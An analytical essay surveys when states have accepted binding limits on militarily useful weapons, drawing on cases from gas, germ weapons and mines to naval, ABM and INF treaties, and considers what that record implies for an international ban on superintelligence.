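# When states accept binding limits on useful weapons, and what this implies for a ban on superintelligence

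## What is a binding limit on a weapon, and when has one worked?

Arms control is any restraint, agreed or tacit, that states accept on developing, holding, deploying or using weapons. Ancient Indian law codes forbade poisoned arrows, a church council condemned the crossbow in 1139, and in the twentieth century the great powers wrote treaties on poison gas, battleships, biological weapons and nuclear missiles. But states have usually armed without any agreed limit. Restraint requires rivals to trust each other when they are least inclined to, and the inspections that might justify that trust can also show an enemy where to strike.

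A ban on superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, would require states to give up in advance something their armed forces might want very much. The record of earlier weapons limits is the main evidence on whether states would agree to such a ban and keep to it, but that record is mixed and needs careful interpretation.

### Four kinds of limit

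Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort limits by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Non-proliferation agreements apply earliest and keep a technology from states that lack it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons. A ban on possession lets any state have the underlying technology but prohibits making or storing the weapon, as the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 does for anti-personnel mines. A numerical cap limits how many weapons each side may have, as New START (2011) did for American and Russian strategic nuclear arms. Rules on use restrict only what armies do with a weapon in war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of gas but let its members stockpile it.

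A limit is binding when a state has accepted it as an obligation on its own forces, normally by treaty. No court can compel the United States, Russia or China to honour such an obligation, and Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on whether it succeeds. Armies used gas in the First World War despite a treaty. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from deploying neutron bombs (nuclear warheads that kill mainly by radiation), although no agreement required them to.

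On this account, states hold back mostly because they fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* draws on the political scientist James Morrow, who examined violations of the law of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that a breach by one side almost always brought a breach by the other. But he also found that treaties helped both armies settle on the same limits, and that in democracies domestic institutions made governments somewhat slower to abandon those limits after an enemy had broken them.

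A written obligation can also require a government to admit inspectors or destroy its stocks, which is hard to arrange by tacit understanding. And it can set the conditions under which it ends. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, for example, declared that the Geneva Protocol would stop binding them if another nation failed to keep it.

### Counting successes

Signatures are a poor measure of whether a limit has worked. By 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members, but the United States, Russia and China were not among them. The legal scholar Crootof (2015) argues that a ban is hard to call successful if most of the world ratifies it but the weapon's makers and users do not. She counts a ban as successful only if states both enact it and use the weapon less as a result. Scharre and Lamberth apply a broader test, asking whether states have restrained themselves in developing, producing, deploying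 or using the weapon. They allow for partial success, since almost every agreement has had violators.

They apply that test in a summary table of 44 entries, from the ancient prohibitions to the 2008 cluster munitions ban, with verdicts as of October 2022. The entries divide by verdict as follows.

| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 15 | Expanding bullets in battle, weapons in Antarctica, blinding lasers |
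| Largely or generally successful | 9 | Chemical weapons, biological weapons, the NPT |
| Successful but under threat | 1 | Tacit restraint on anti-satellite weapons |
| Partial, mixed or overtaken by technology | 4 | Incendiary weapons, missile export controls |
| Short-lived | 3 | Bombing from balloons, the naval treaties of 1922–1936 |
| Collapsed | 3 | Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe |
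| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarines, bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient bans on poisoned, fire-tipped and concealed weapons |

These figures don't give a reliable success rate, even though 24 of the 44 entries fall in the top two rows. The entries differ greatly in weight. One covers five nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, while the Outer Space Treaty accounts for two entries. The verdicts are also coarse. Scharre and Lamberth rate the cluster munitions ban as generally successful in the table, but in their text they judge it less successful than the mine ban and list recent use by Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia. All three of the purely tacit restraints count as successes, perhaps because tacit restraints that failed left no record.

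None of the three entries that regulate how armies may use a weapon without banning it is a clear success. The rules for submarines and the 1980 rules for land mines failed, and those for incendiary weapons had mixed results. Six of the fifteen best results concern limits that Lamberth and Scharre class as pre-emptive: those on Antarctica, the moon, the seabed, weapons of mass destruction in space, environmental warfare and blinding lasers. These successes are weaker evidence that states will give up useful weapons, because a state gives up little by promising, for example, not to arm the moon.

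### Three lists of conditions

To explain why some of these limits held, Watts (2015), a law professor and army reserve lawyer, proposes six properties of weapons that make states more or less willing to accept legal restraint, in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. Crootof draws on the best-known attempted bans, including those on the crossbow and the submarine, to identify eight traits that seem to make a ban more likely to succeed.

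Scharre and Lamberth build on both and group their conditions into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, or how much a state wants to keep the weapon weighed against how much it wants to keep it from its enemies. Feasibility is whether states can define the limit clearly, comply with it, verify that others comply, and get enough participants.

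| Condition | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military usefulness | Effectiveness | Ineffective weapon; other means to the same end | Military value |
| Cruelty or indiscriminate harm | Wounds that field hospitals cannot treat | Superfluous injury; inherently indiscriminate effects | Perceived horribleness |
| Threat to the existing order | Disruptiveness | Not listed | Part of horribleness |
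| Place in existing arsenals | Novelty; deployment | Not listed, though she applies it to autonomous weapons | Discussed under emerging technology |
| Clear wording | Not listed | Clear and narrow prohibition | Clarity |
| Ability to comply | Not listed | Not listed | Capacity to comply |
| Verification | Not listed | Touched on under clarity | Capacity to verify |
| Participation | Not listed | Sufficient state commitment | Number of states needed |
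| Earlier law | Not listed | Prior regulation | Discussed as path dependence |
| Public opinion | Notoriety | Public concern and civil society | Stigma, discussed as something that builds over time |

The lists agree most on the first row. Watts divides effectiveness into access, the power to reach enemies who were out of reach before, and dominance, the power to win outright. He expects that any new weapon with a war-winning capacity like that of nuclear arms would be just as hard to regulate. Crootof finds that most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, unique in what they could do. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit.

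This is weaker support than three independent findings would be, because Scharre and Lamberth started from the other two lists and all three draw on much the same cases. The authors also disagree about whether chemical weapons, a central case, were useful. Watts holds that they never offered enough advantage to count as effective. Crootof thinks they proved useful in many situations, and treats the ban on them as an exception to the rule. Scharre and Lamberth are closer to Crootof, pointing out that the threat of gas alone forces an enemy to fight in masks. A century after armies first used gas on a large scale, specialists still disagree about whether it was useful, which suggests that usefulness is hard to measure.

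The lists differ partly because they were written to explain different things. Watts is concerned with the law of war, which mostly governs use, so his criteria do not include verification or the number of parties. In his reading, nuclear weapons have escaped all but the most general legal principles, while Scharre and Lamberth count several nuclear limits as successes. Both are accurate, because the nuclear powers refused rules against using the bomb but accepted limits on spreading it, testing it, placing it in certain locations and adding to their stocks.

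Disruptive weapons are those that threaten to overturn the military or social order. Scharre and Lamberth treat that threat as a reason why powerful states seek a limit, and Watts treats it as a strong sign that the limit will fail. Both can be right, because states may seek a limit that then fails, as happened with the crossbow.

Scharre and Lamberth summarise Crootof as saying that weapons which cause needless suffering are more likely to be banned, but her own text is more sceptical. She observes that campaigners make the charge of needless suffering against nearly every weapon, and that the argument does little by itself to make a ban more likely. It helps indirectly, when the injuries arouse public concern.

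No one has assigned weights to these conditions. Crootof says she does not rank her factors, and Watts concedes that politics, culture, timing and personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon. None of the three lists therefore gives a definite forecast for a weapon that scores well on four conditions and badly on two.

### The selection problem

A more basic difficulty is that states choose which treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, arguing against scholars they called the managerial school. Those scholars had observed that states mostly keep their agreements even though violators are seldom punished, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

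Downs and colleagues reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now have 75 percent fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and she counts the mistakes. Both counts are low and about equal, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, and she can't judge the value of rehearsals by counting mistakes unless she also measures how difficult the music was.

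For treaties, the measure of difficulty that Downs and colleagues propose is depth of cooperation: how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements are harder to sustain, for a reason that a short formula can show. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating for one period, *L* what it loses in each later period while the other side punishes it, and δ (a number between 0 and 1) the weight it gives to each period relative to the one before. The threat of punishment for *T* periods keeps the state honest if

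*G* ≤ *L*(δ + δ² + … + δ^*T*).

As an agreement gets deeper, the temptation to cheat, *G*, grows faster than the benefits of cooperation that a cheat would lose, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent and the discount factor δ is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threatened punishment of two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37 percent.

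Downs and colleagues see the same shallowness in much of nuclear arms control. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, of 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. SALT II, of 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties cut deeper. START reduced warheads by about 40 percent, but they hesitate to count this as deep cooperation because the Soviet system, whose behaviour would be the baseline for comparison, was disappearing. Scharre and Lamberth group SALT and START in a single entry, which they mark as successful.

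The lists of conditions have the same problem. If states mainly sign agreements that require them to give up little, then limits on feeble weapons will be both common and well kept, and low military value will look like the reason for success even if the treaties changed nothing. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that showing compliance figures may mislead doesn't prove that enforcement is what makes deep agreements hold. They also grant that their argument loses its force if the temptation to cheat is rarer than game theorists assume.

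The NPT shows how hard it is to separate a treaty's effect from the motives of those who join it. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that only North Korea has ever withdrawn and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The treaty may have caused that record, or the countries most interested in nuclear weapons may have stayed out, since India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that quantitative studies have reached different results and that the question may be "unidentified", meaning that no analysis of the available data can isolate the treaty's effect.

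Comparing a state's conduct with a baseline gives better evidence of a limit's effect than a compliance rate does. The baseline can be the state's position at signing or the trend in the years before, as Downs and colleagues suggest. Procurement plans are a more precise baseline, where historians can obtain them. SALT II does badly on that test because its limits closely matched what both sides already planned to build.

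Destroying working weapons is more persuasive evidence, because it reverses an investment. CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* reports that 96 percent of declared chemical stocks had been destroyed by about 2017, and that treaty members had destroyed more than 53 million land mines. But Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many governments, in the calm after the Cold War, felt they were giving up mines they were not using anyway. Restraint during a war in which the weapon would have helped is stronger evidence, and so is a rush to build the weapon once a treaty lapses. Changes by states outside a treaty are also some evidence. The United States never joined the mine ban, but in 2014 it confined its use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. CSIS reports the argument that such changes show a treaty's influence on opinion, but accepts that the causal link is hard to prove.

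### What a ban on superintelligence would be

Superintelligence means an AI system that would greatly exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to military planning, though definitions differ and a treaty would have to settle on one. A ban would resemble the bans on possession, and it would be pre-emptive, because states would be renouncing a system before any of them had it. A ban that covered only companies would be ordinary regulation, which a government can enforce with licences, inspectors and courts. But to extend it to armed forces and intelligence agencies, each government would have to forbid its most secretive institutions to build, buy or commission such a system, and then convince its rivals that it had done so. If the ban left those institutions out, it would be nearly worthless to a rival, who would have to assume that the work had moved to the military.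 Leaving companies out would not work either, because private industry and research organisations do most of the development of AI, as Lamberth and Scharre point out.

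## Do states give up only weapons they find of little use?

The three lists agree most on the condition of military usefulness. Morton Royse made an older and much stricter claim about it in a 1928 study of aerial bombardment, writing that the rules of war restrict a weapon more or less in inverse proportion to its effectiveness. If he was right, how much soldiers value a weapon is enough to predict whether a ban on it will hold, and no other conditions are needed.

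Scharre and Lamberth defend a weaker version of Royse's claim. They agree that many successful limits cover weapons that aren't particularly effective, but they think it too simple to conclude that states can never ban a weapon with military value. A government may give up a useful weapon if it finds the weapon horrible enough. If two weapons were equally useful, Royse would expect states to treat them about equally, while Scharre and Lamberth would expect states to ban the crueller one first.

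### Gas and the atomic bomb

Almost every state has renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to military value, because a nuclear weapon gives its owner a decisive advantage that nothing else supplies. Horror alone cannot explain the difference, since nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, kill more civilians and do lasting damage to the environment.

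Watts gives the same explanation with a qualification. The bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 ended the war or greatly shortened it, but he notes that specialists have long doubted whether anyone could win a war between two nuclear powers. A weapon that can't win such a war may still deter one, and the nuclear states keep their arsenals to win wars or to deter them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but the judges could not agree that the weapons were illegal in themselves.

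This comparison supports Royse, but nuclear weapons are an extreme case. Watts also makes a closer comparison, between gas and incendiary weapons such as flamethrowers. Both can reach soldiers sheltered from bullets in trenches and bunkers, and both cause terrible injuries. Fire works better against these soldiers because gas is expensive and slow to take effect, lingers on the ground, and may blow back over the troops who released it. States have banned gas outright, but they restrict incendiaries only near concentrations of civilians and leave armies free to use them against enemy soldiers.

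Gas still has military value because it forces soldiers to wear masks that make breathing hard, narrow their view and spoil their aim. Scharre and Lamberth argue that if military value were all that mattered, far more states would use chemical weapons in battle. Governments have used them when they did not expect retaliation in kind. Bashar al-Assad gassed his own people in Syria without fear of retribution, whereas Germany in the Second World War never used gas against a power that could retaliate with it.

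American officials expected the same behaviour from Moscow. In *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), they judged that the Soviet Union would not start using gas in a conventional war against an opponent able to retaliate in kind. But they thought Soviet forces would not hesitate to use it if the enemy used it first, and would use it in a general nuclear war if they saw an advantage. A government would act this way if it found gas useful but feared retaliation.

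Tear gas fits Royse's argument less well. American forces used it extensively in Vietnam, sometimes together with high explosives, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to be able to use it in future wars because they found it useful. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibited its use against enemy soldiers, but police may still use it against rioters. The United States joined the convention, although it claims some exceptions.

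A weapon's "usefulness" can mean its value when only one side uses it or its value when both sides do. Gas is useful in the first sense but not very useful in the second, since both armies end up in masks and neither gains much. Nuclear weapons are useful in both senses, because an arsenal still deters attack when the enemy has one too. Gas fits Royse's rule only if usefulness is defined in the second sense, and then its low value comes partly from the enemy's ability to respond. Moral rejection of gas has also given states another reason not to use it, which makes it even harder to tell how much of their restraint is due to its low military value.

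### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 is a better test, because government papers record how useful officials thought the weapons were before they gave them up. According to summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, recommended that the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for defence and foreign policy, review the chemical and biological programmes immediately.

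The review began from a low base. The council's staff reported that the country had no comprehensive or coherent policy from which to decide what the programmes were for, as the State Department's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* records. Officials then had to choose between three courses for biological weapons:

- keep a full capability, including lethal agents, to deter, to retaliate and to allow first use;
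- keep only incapacitating agents, which make people ill without usually killing them;
- keep only research and development, either for offence and defence or for defence alone.

The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, which Henry Kissinger had for a meeting on 30 October 1969, sets out the reasoning. The first course made sense only if germ weapons could deter an enemy or serve for retaliation, and the notes call both ideas "doubtful at best". Incapacitating agents seemed useful mainly for striking first against an unsophisticated enemy. Officials also doubted that either kind would work reliably or stay under control.

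Research for defence alone had general support, and the Pentagon's civilian leaders recommended it. According to the notes, however, the Joint Chiefs might still want lethal agents for possible deterrence, and incapacitating agents for targets such as amphibious landing areas. Military opinion was therefore less uniform than the outcome suggests.

Nuclear weapons already supplied most of what germ weapons might have offered. Participants at a meeting in Massachusetts concluded that biological agents added nothing to the American nuclear deterrent, but they thought chemical weapons might provide an acceptable middle ground in a future land war. Kissinger's notes also include the question of whether retaliation with gas gave the president a real "middle option" between conventional and nuclear war.

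Officials were willing to pay for that option, within limits. Preparing for full-scale retaliation against a large Soviet gas attack would have cost $2–3 billion or more, since it required at least tripling overseas stocks and greatly enlarging the stockpile at home. Only the Joint Chiefs favoured doing so. The Pentagon's civilian leaders thought a much smaller stock would deter an attack, and that preparing for the extreme case was redundant because neither side could ignore nuclear weapons. The United States kept chemical weapons for retaliation and gave up biological ones.

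The choice was also less of a sacrifice than it appeared. According to the notes, with a research base and the existing production plant in readiness, the country could quickly start making biological agents for offensive use. Confining the programme to defence would also allow Washington to support a British draft treaty against biological warfare that it would otherwise have had to oppose.

Nixon announced the results on 25 November 1969 in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, after briefing congressional leaders. Kissinger instructed a committee of senior officials in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* to review the remaining biological research every year. In February 1970 the government also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and over the next three years it destroyed its entire biological stockpile.

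According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the American offensive biological weapons programme had finally reached fruition after 25 years when Nixon ended it. If that is right, technical failure can't explain the decision. But a weapon may perform well in trials and still be of little use to a government that has a more reliable way to threaten the same enemy.

That explanation fits a nuclear superpower better than a state with no nuclear arsenal, which might see germs as its only means of threatening mass death. It did not hold even for both superpowers. The Soviet Union had a vast nuclear arsenal and was in a similar strategic position to the United States, but it reached the opposite conclusion about biological weapons. It joined the 1972 convention against them and, with no inspectors to stop it, secretly continued its programme.

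### A legal alternative to the blinding laser

In 1969 nuclear weapons were the substitute for biological weapons. Diplomats can also write a substitute into a ban by leaving a less offensive weapon legal. A state that gives up a weapon then loses roughly the difference in military value between that weapon and the best permitted alternative, so it loses almost nothing when the two are nearly equal.

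Sweden and Switzerland began the campaign for the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons in 1986, when they proposed a draft resolution against such weapons at a conference of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Most governments knew little about the technology and regarded it as science fiction. That changed in early 1995, when sellers advertised two types of laser that could blind soldiers. The United States, which had opposed a ban, reversed its position and cancelled its research programme on blinding lasers shortly before the next negotiations.

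The American concession was narrow. William Perry, the secretary of defence, announced that his department prohibited lasers meant to blind. Officials later said that a ban should cover intentional blinding but not accidental injuries from lasers built for other purposes. Armies could keep using lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and communicate. According to Watts, the US Army had at least ten laser weapon systems in development when the states met, but these seem to have been intended mainly to disable optical sensors.

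The protocol also left "dazzlers" legal. These lasers blind a person only temporarily, which may be enough for a soldier trying to stop an enemy from aiming. Scharre and Lamberth credit the ban's narrow scope for much of its success. They admit that it isn't obvious why blinding a man with a laser is worse than killing him. But a government could sign without answering that question, since its army could still have nearly the same effect on the battlefield without the permanent injury.

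States also gave up little when they banned weapons that wound with fragments X-rays can't detect. A bullet that leaves glass in the body makes the surgeon's work harder, but it does not stop a soldier any better than an ordinary bullet. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet during the First World War without a treaty, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners caught with one. Its soldiers could fight with a plain bayonet instead.

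These cases show how negotiators can design a ban that requires states to give up little, but they are poor evidence that states will give up something valuable. The closer the substitute comes to the banned weapon, the less the ban changes what armies can do. That matters little for lasers, where the aim was to prevent a particular injury, but it would matter a great deal if the danger lay in the military capability itself. Even a ban that takes little away from states can be slow to agree. Nine years passed between the first resolution and the protocol.

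### The value of a weapon changes

Governments often have to judge a weapon's usefulness before they know what it can do. In 1899 the states meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. They made the ban temporary because balloons were inaccurate but delegates expected better, steerable airships before long. By 1907 aircraft looked much more promising, and the attempt to renew the ban failed to win general support.

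Each country's position on renewing the 1899 ban matched its prospects in the air. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed renewal. Britain had refused to ratify the ban, but by 1907 it feared that air power would threaten its navy's supremacy, and it supported an extension. By the end of the First World War, every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities. Scharre and Lamberth add that the delegates of 1899 had not foreseen how little anyone could do to defend against air attack.

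Royse's rule explains why France and Germany resisted a ban, but it explains Britain's position less well. Britain wanted a ban partly because it thought aircraft would be effective in its rivals' hands. A single figure for a weapon's military value leaves out how much the weapon would help a government's own forces compared with everyone else's.

Royse's rule also would not lead us to expect the ban on expanding bullets, because Britain, the state that valued them most, gave them up. British officers had complained that ordinary rifle bullets too often failed to stop a charging man. They wanted expanding bullets for colonial wars and defended them at The Hague in 1899. Some of Britain's rivals supported a ban because they expected it to hurt Britain most. Britain accepted the ban in 1907 to protect its reputation, although some of its soldiers still wanted the bullets.

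The recent withdrawals from the land mine and cluster munition treaties show that a weapon can become more valuable after states have banned it. Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the convention that bans them, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave. Its government argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out a weapon that works against massed troops, particularly when Russia was using it in Ukraine.

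Less than two weeks later, on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland announced on 1 April that it also planned to leave. The treaty requires six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

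Anti-personnel mines had changed little since these countries renounced them, but a Russian invasion had become more likely, and the war in Ukraine had shown how much minefields can slow an attacking army. Russia had never joined the treaty, so these countries could not expect it to forgo mines in return. Their governments had lost little by giving up mines they were not using in a safe decade, but the ban became a serious handicap when they began to prepare for war.

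Finland fits that account less well. It stayed outside the mine ban treaty until 2012 because its army relied on mines to defend a long land border, and after joining it destroyed about a million of them. It therefore accepted a real military disadvantage, which it later decided was too great.

Six NATO members share a land border with Russia. Five of them have left the mine ban, and the sixth, Norway, declined to follow them in 2025. The departures support the view that governments abandon a limit when they come to need the weapon, but Norway's choice suggests that bordering Russia does not by itself decide whether a state leaves. Neither side's public statements are a neutral measure of how useful mines are, because the departing governments had good reason to stress their military value and campaigners for a ban have reason to play it down.

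### Can anyone measure usefulness before a ban succeeds?

The claim that states give up only useless weapons can easily become circular. If an analyst judges a weapon to be of little use because its ban held, or too valuable to give up because its ban failed, no outcome could count against the claim. Watts comes close to this reasoning when he suggests that the bans on undetectable fragments, gas and germs may reflect the weapons' relative ineffectiveness as much as the suffering they cause.

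Some independent evidence suggests that gas was of little use. The First World War, fought before the Geneva Protocol of 1925, did not show that gas could win wars. But armies kept stocks of gas for decades after the protocol, and in 1969 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted billions of dollars' worth more. Those decisions are also independent evidence, and they suggest that military planners thought gas worth having.

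A state's past spending on a weapon is probably a better guide to how useful it finds the weapon than what it says during negotiations. By this measure, states do resist bans more when they find the weapon useful. Watts observes that the United States, Russia and China, which had invested most heavily in land mines and cluster munitions, have been especially unwilling to prohibit them. He also finds that states are sometimes willing to regulate how they use a widely deployed weapon that they won't give up. But past spending is a weaker guide for a new weapon, since no state has yet had the chance to build up a stockpile.

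The US government papers from 1969 come closest to a fair test of whether states give up only weapons they find of little use. Officials rated the usefulness of biological weapons as low before the president renounced them, and gave a higher rating to chemical weapons, which the country kept. This supports the idea that usefulness matters, though political pressure may have influenced the ratings. It is still one decision by one government, and the Soviet Union's conduct shows that it did not share the low estimate of biological weapons.

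Usefulness therefore predicts states' choices best at the extremes. States readily ban a weapon that adds almost nothing to those they may legally use, and they keep one that they consider decisive and can't replace. Gas, expanding bullets and land mines fall between those extremes. Armies wanted them, but many states renounced them anyway. To forecast how states will treat such a weapon, an analyst would need to know what each government expects to gain from it, what else would do the same job, and whether the government's enemies would have it too.

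## Why have states sometimes limited weapons they valued?

A government may want a weapon badly and still be better off if neither it nor its enemy has one. The great powers limited battleships in 1922, missile defences in 1972 and medium-range missiles in 1987, and each time senior officials on at least one side had wanted to keep the weapons or build more. These cases are hard to reconcile with Royse's rule that states restrict weapons in inverse proportion to their effectiveness.

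### The shared interest of enemies

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the usual explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each arms for its own safety. Its neighbours can't be sure the arms are only for defence, so they arm as well. Both sides may end up poorer and less safe even if neither meant to attack.

In the dilemma's harshest form, each government would most like to be the only one with the weapon and least like to be the only one without it. It would rather that neither side had the weapon than that both did. But whatever the other side does, each government does better by building, so both build and both get their third choice out of four.

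Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state then can't protect itself without threatening its neighbours, and each state has a reason to strike first. The dilemma is mildest when defending is easier and the weapons are easy to tell apart, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others.

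Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin concluded in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies who expect to remain enemies can still cooperate to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it comes, and to spend less on preparing for it. Such cooperation is uncommon. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 written arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

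A shared interest isn't the only reason to sign. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes, each of which rests on a theory of what causes war:

- **Disarmament** appeals to people who blame war on arms makers and military lobbies, and who hope that each treaty will weaken them.
- **Stability** appeals to those who blame particular weapons, especially weapons that reward striking first.
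- **Advantage** appeals to those who blame aggressive states, and who want a treaty to hold back a dangerous rival more than it holds back their own country.

Maurer suggests several reasons why a rival might sign a treaty designed to hold it back. Its negotiators may be tricked, or its leader may need a diplomatic success for domestic political reasons. Each side may gain an advantage in a different place, or the two sides may disagree about whom the treaty will favour in the long run.

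### Battleships and bases, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had costly battleship programmes under way or planned. Japan's navy took close to a third of the government's budget in 1921, Britain was deep in debt, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet it had approved in 1916. The three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

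| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The five governments also agreed to scrap older and unfinished ships, to lay down almost no new capital ships for ten years, and to build none above 35,000 tons.

Japan had wanted seven tons of capital ships for every ten American tons. American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and learned that Japan would settle for six. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific further, so an American fleet sent to fight near Japan would have had no secure harbour within reach. Maurer describes this as a trade of different advantages, in which the United States kept the larger fleet and Japan became much stronger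 in its own region. The terms also served stability by making each country harder for the other to attack.

The competition soon moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped cruiser fleets too. Many Japanese naval officers resented the inferior ratio. In December 1934, after its army had seized Manchuria and it had left the League of Nations, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. Maurer adds that Japan had cheated on its naval commitments.

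### Missile defences, 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which shoots down incoming warheads, might tempt a country to attack first. The country could hope to destroy many of its rival's missiles in the attack and stop most of those fired back. Its rival would then want more missiles, to be sure that enough got through. Many American strategists concluded that both superpowers were safest when neither could defend itself against the other's missiles, a condition known as mutual vulnerability.

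In a secret letter of January 1967, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was under great pressure both to deploy defences and to build more weapons that could penetrate Soviet defences. He argued that if he did, Moscow would feel bound to follow, and both countries would incur "colossal costs" without becoming much safer.

Johnson left office before talks could begin, and Nixon's administration was divided. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than any Soviet one. In March 1969 he proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen major sites. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban missile defences as soon as possible.

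Congress did much to settle the argument. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for Safeguard's first phase only on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. Laird concluded he would not get his twelve sites soon, so he began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress had authorised. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and Moscow accepted the idea almost at once.

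Laird then changed his mind. When it looked as though Congress might pay for four sites, the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Later it proposed that the United States place thousands of short-range interceptors beside its missile silos while the Soviet Union kept only its site at Moscow. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviet Union would never accept unequal limits. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, and a later agreement cut this to one.

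The United States gave up ten of the twelve sites in Laird's plan, but at first almost nothing that Congress had authorised. The treaty also ruled out the much larger systems that the Pentagon hoped to build later, though it left some chance of building them by allowing research on new kinds of defence, some testing, and withdrawal if a country's "supreme interests" were at stake. In Maurer's account, officials who wanted stability got immediate limits, while those who wanted advantage got time to develop better technology.

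By the late 1990s, supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready, and they worried about smaller arsenals such as North Korea's. Russia refused to change the terms of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave it. Perkovich says Russia was complying at the time. The Soviet Union had earlier broken the treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but had corrected the violation.

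Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, written for an institute sceptical of arms control, that the treaty's logic was mistaken. The Soviet Union greatly increased its strategic warheads after 1972, although the United States had given up a nationwide defence. In May 2002, five months after Bush announced the withdrawal, the United States and Russia signed a treaty to reduce their offensive forces. Both facts count against the simple prediction that defences drive the growth of offensive arsenals, but they don't show how many warheads Moscow would have built if it had faced Laird's system.

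### Medium-range missiles, 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of western Europe but not the United States. NATO decided in 1979 to station new American missiles in Europe unless the two sides agreed on limits. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side should have any of these missiles.

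Perkovich reports that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded Reagan to make the offer partly because hawkish governments sometimes have to be seen pursuing arms control before Congress will pay for new weapons. Six years later, to general surprise, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the offer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

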